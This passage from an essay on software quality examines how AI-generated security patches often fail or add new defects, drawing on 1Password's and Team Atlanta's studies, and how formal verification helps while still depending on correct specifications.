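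The result changes if the tools can't find some defects. Suppose the project adds 300 defects per release and the tools never find 10% of them. After 20 releases, the project has 600 of these defects as well as 270 ordinary ones. The total of 870 is almost as many as before AI. Most of the remaining defects would need a different kind of search, and people might look much better than the tools at finding them.

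Repairs can add defects too. The security company 1Password tested this on six recent vulnerabilities whose repairs involved several files, functions or routes through the code. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports the results for 6,080 patches by ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8:

| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
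| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Over a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile. They blocked a known route to the weakness but left the weakness in place.

These figures are worse than developers should expect in ordinary use. The researchers included misleading instructions in some tests. The share of clean fixes was 31% with vetted information and 15% with wrong information. They also chose difficult flaws and used default settings and cost limits, which critics said held the models back. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet explain that they had each model grade both models' patches, then averaged the grades because the two models judged their own work differently.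 No human programmers attempted the same repairs.

Team Atlanta got much better results with older models. The best combination correctly repaired about 45 of 63 crashes, compared with 33 for a 2025 system. The agents had an input that triggered the crash and up to three attempts, with error messages in between. The team also hadn't chosen the crashes for difficulty. Even so, about a fifth of the best combination's patches that passed every check were wrong, most often because they changed the program's normal behavior.

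The largest category in 1Password's study combines patches that added a flaw with patches that only failed to fix the original one, so we can't use the study to estimate how quickly AI repairs add new defects. Failed repairs are also harmful if a project accepts them and closes the report, because the defect remains but the project believes it is fixed.

*Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (2025) links new vulnerabilities to larger patches that touch more files, and to bug reports that don't describe the expected behaviour. So repair, like review, is harder when the intended behaviour isn't stated.

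### If proofs become cheap

Formal verification would change the problem more than a better reviewer would. A programmer or agent writes a specification in a precise language and a proof that the code meets the specification for every input, and a computer checks the proof. Writing such proofs has usually taken specialists far longer than writing the code. If agents could write them quickly, it wouldn't matter whether the agent that wrote the proof had the same blind spots as the agent that wrote the code, because the checker would reject a proof with a gap.

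Verified code would then be free of defects that violate its specification, even those that only rare inputs expose. Bloch's overflow would make the proof fail at that line, so nobody would need an array of a billion elements to find it. Test coverage would no longer matter for the properties that the proof establishes.

A wrong specification would survive, though. Consider three that somebody might write for the shop's price function:

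- The discount is 60% for members plus 50% for coupon holders. The faulty function meets this for every customer, so the computer certifies that a price of −10 is correct. An agent that derived the specification from the code would probably write this one.
- The price is never below zero or above the base price. The function fails, which exposes the defect. But a function that always returned zero would pass.
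- Members pay 40% of the base price, and coupon holders pay 50%. No program can meet this for a member with a coupon, unless the base price is zero, so any attempt at a proof reveals that the rules conflict.

In the last case, verification does better than a tester who writes one test per rule, because a proof has to cover the customer to whom both rules apply, though somebody still has to decide what that customer should pay.

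The specification can also contain small defects. If a person or an agent wrote "above level 2" in it instead of "level 2 and up", the same mistake as in the membership discount experiment, the proof would guarantee that customers at level 2 get no discount.

Proofs also rest on a model of the machine. Bentley proved his binary search correct for whole numbers, which never overflow as a computer's integers can. Manino and Carretero would have missed SQLite's race if they had treated a checkpoint as one step. A proof about source code also assumes the compiler translates the code correctly, and Lebar's agents found many cases where LLVM might not.

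Reviewers would therefore spend their time on specifications, which are often shorter than the code and easier to discuss with people who don't program. Agents could help by working out surprising consequences of a specification. An agent might report that, under the first specification, when a member with a coupon buys an item priced at 100, the shop pays the member 10. The shop's owner would see that this was wrong without reading any code, and could tell the agent which discount should apply.
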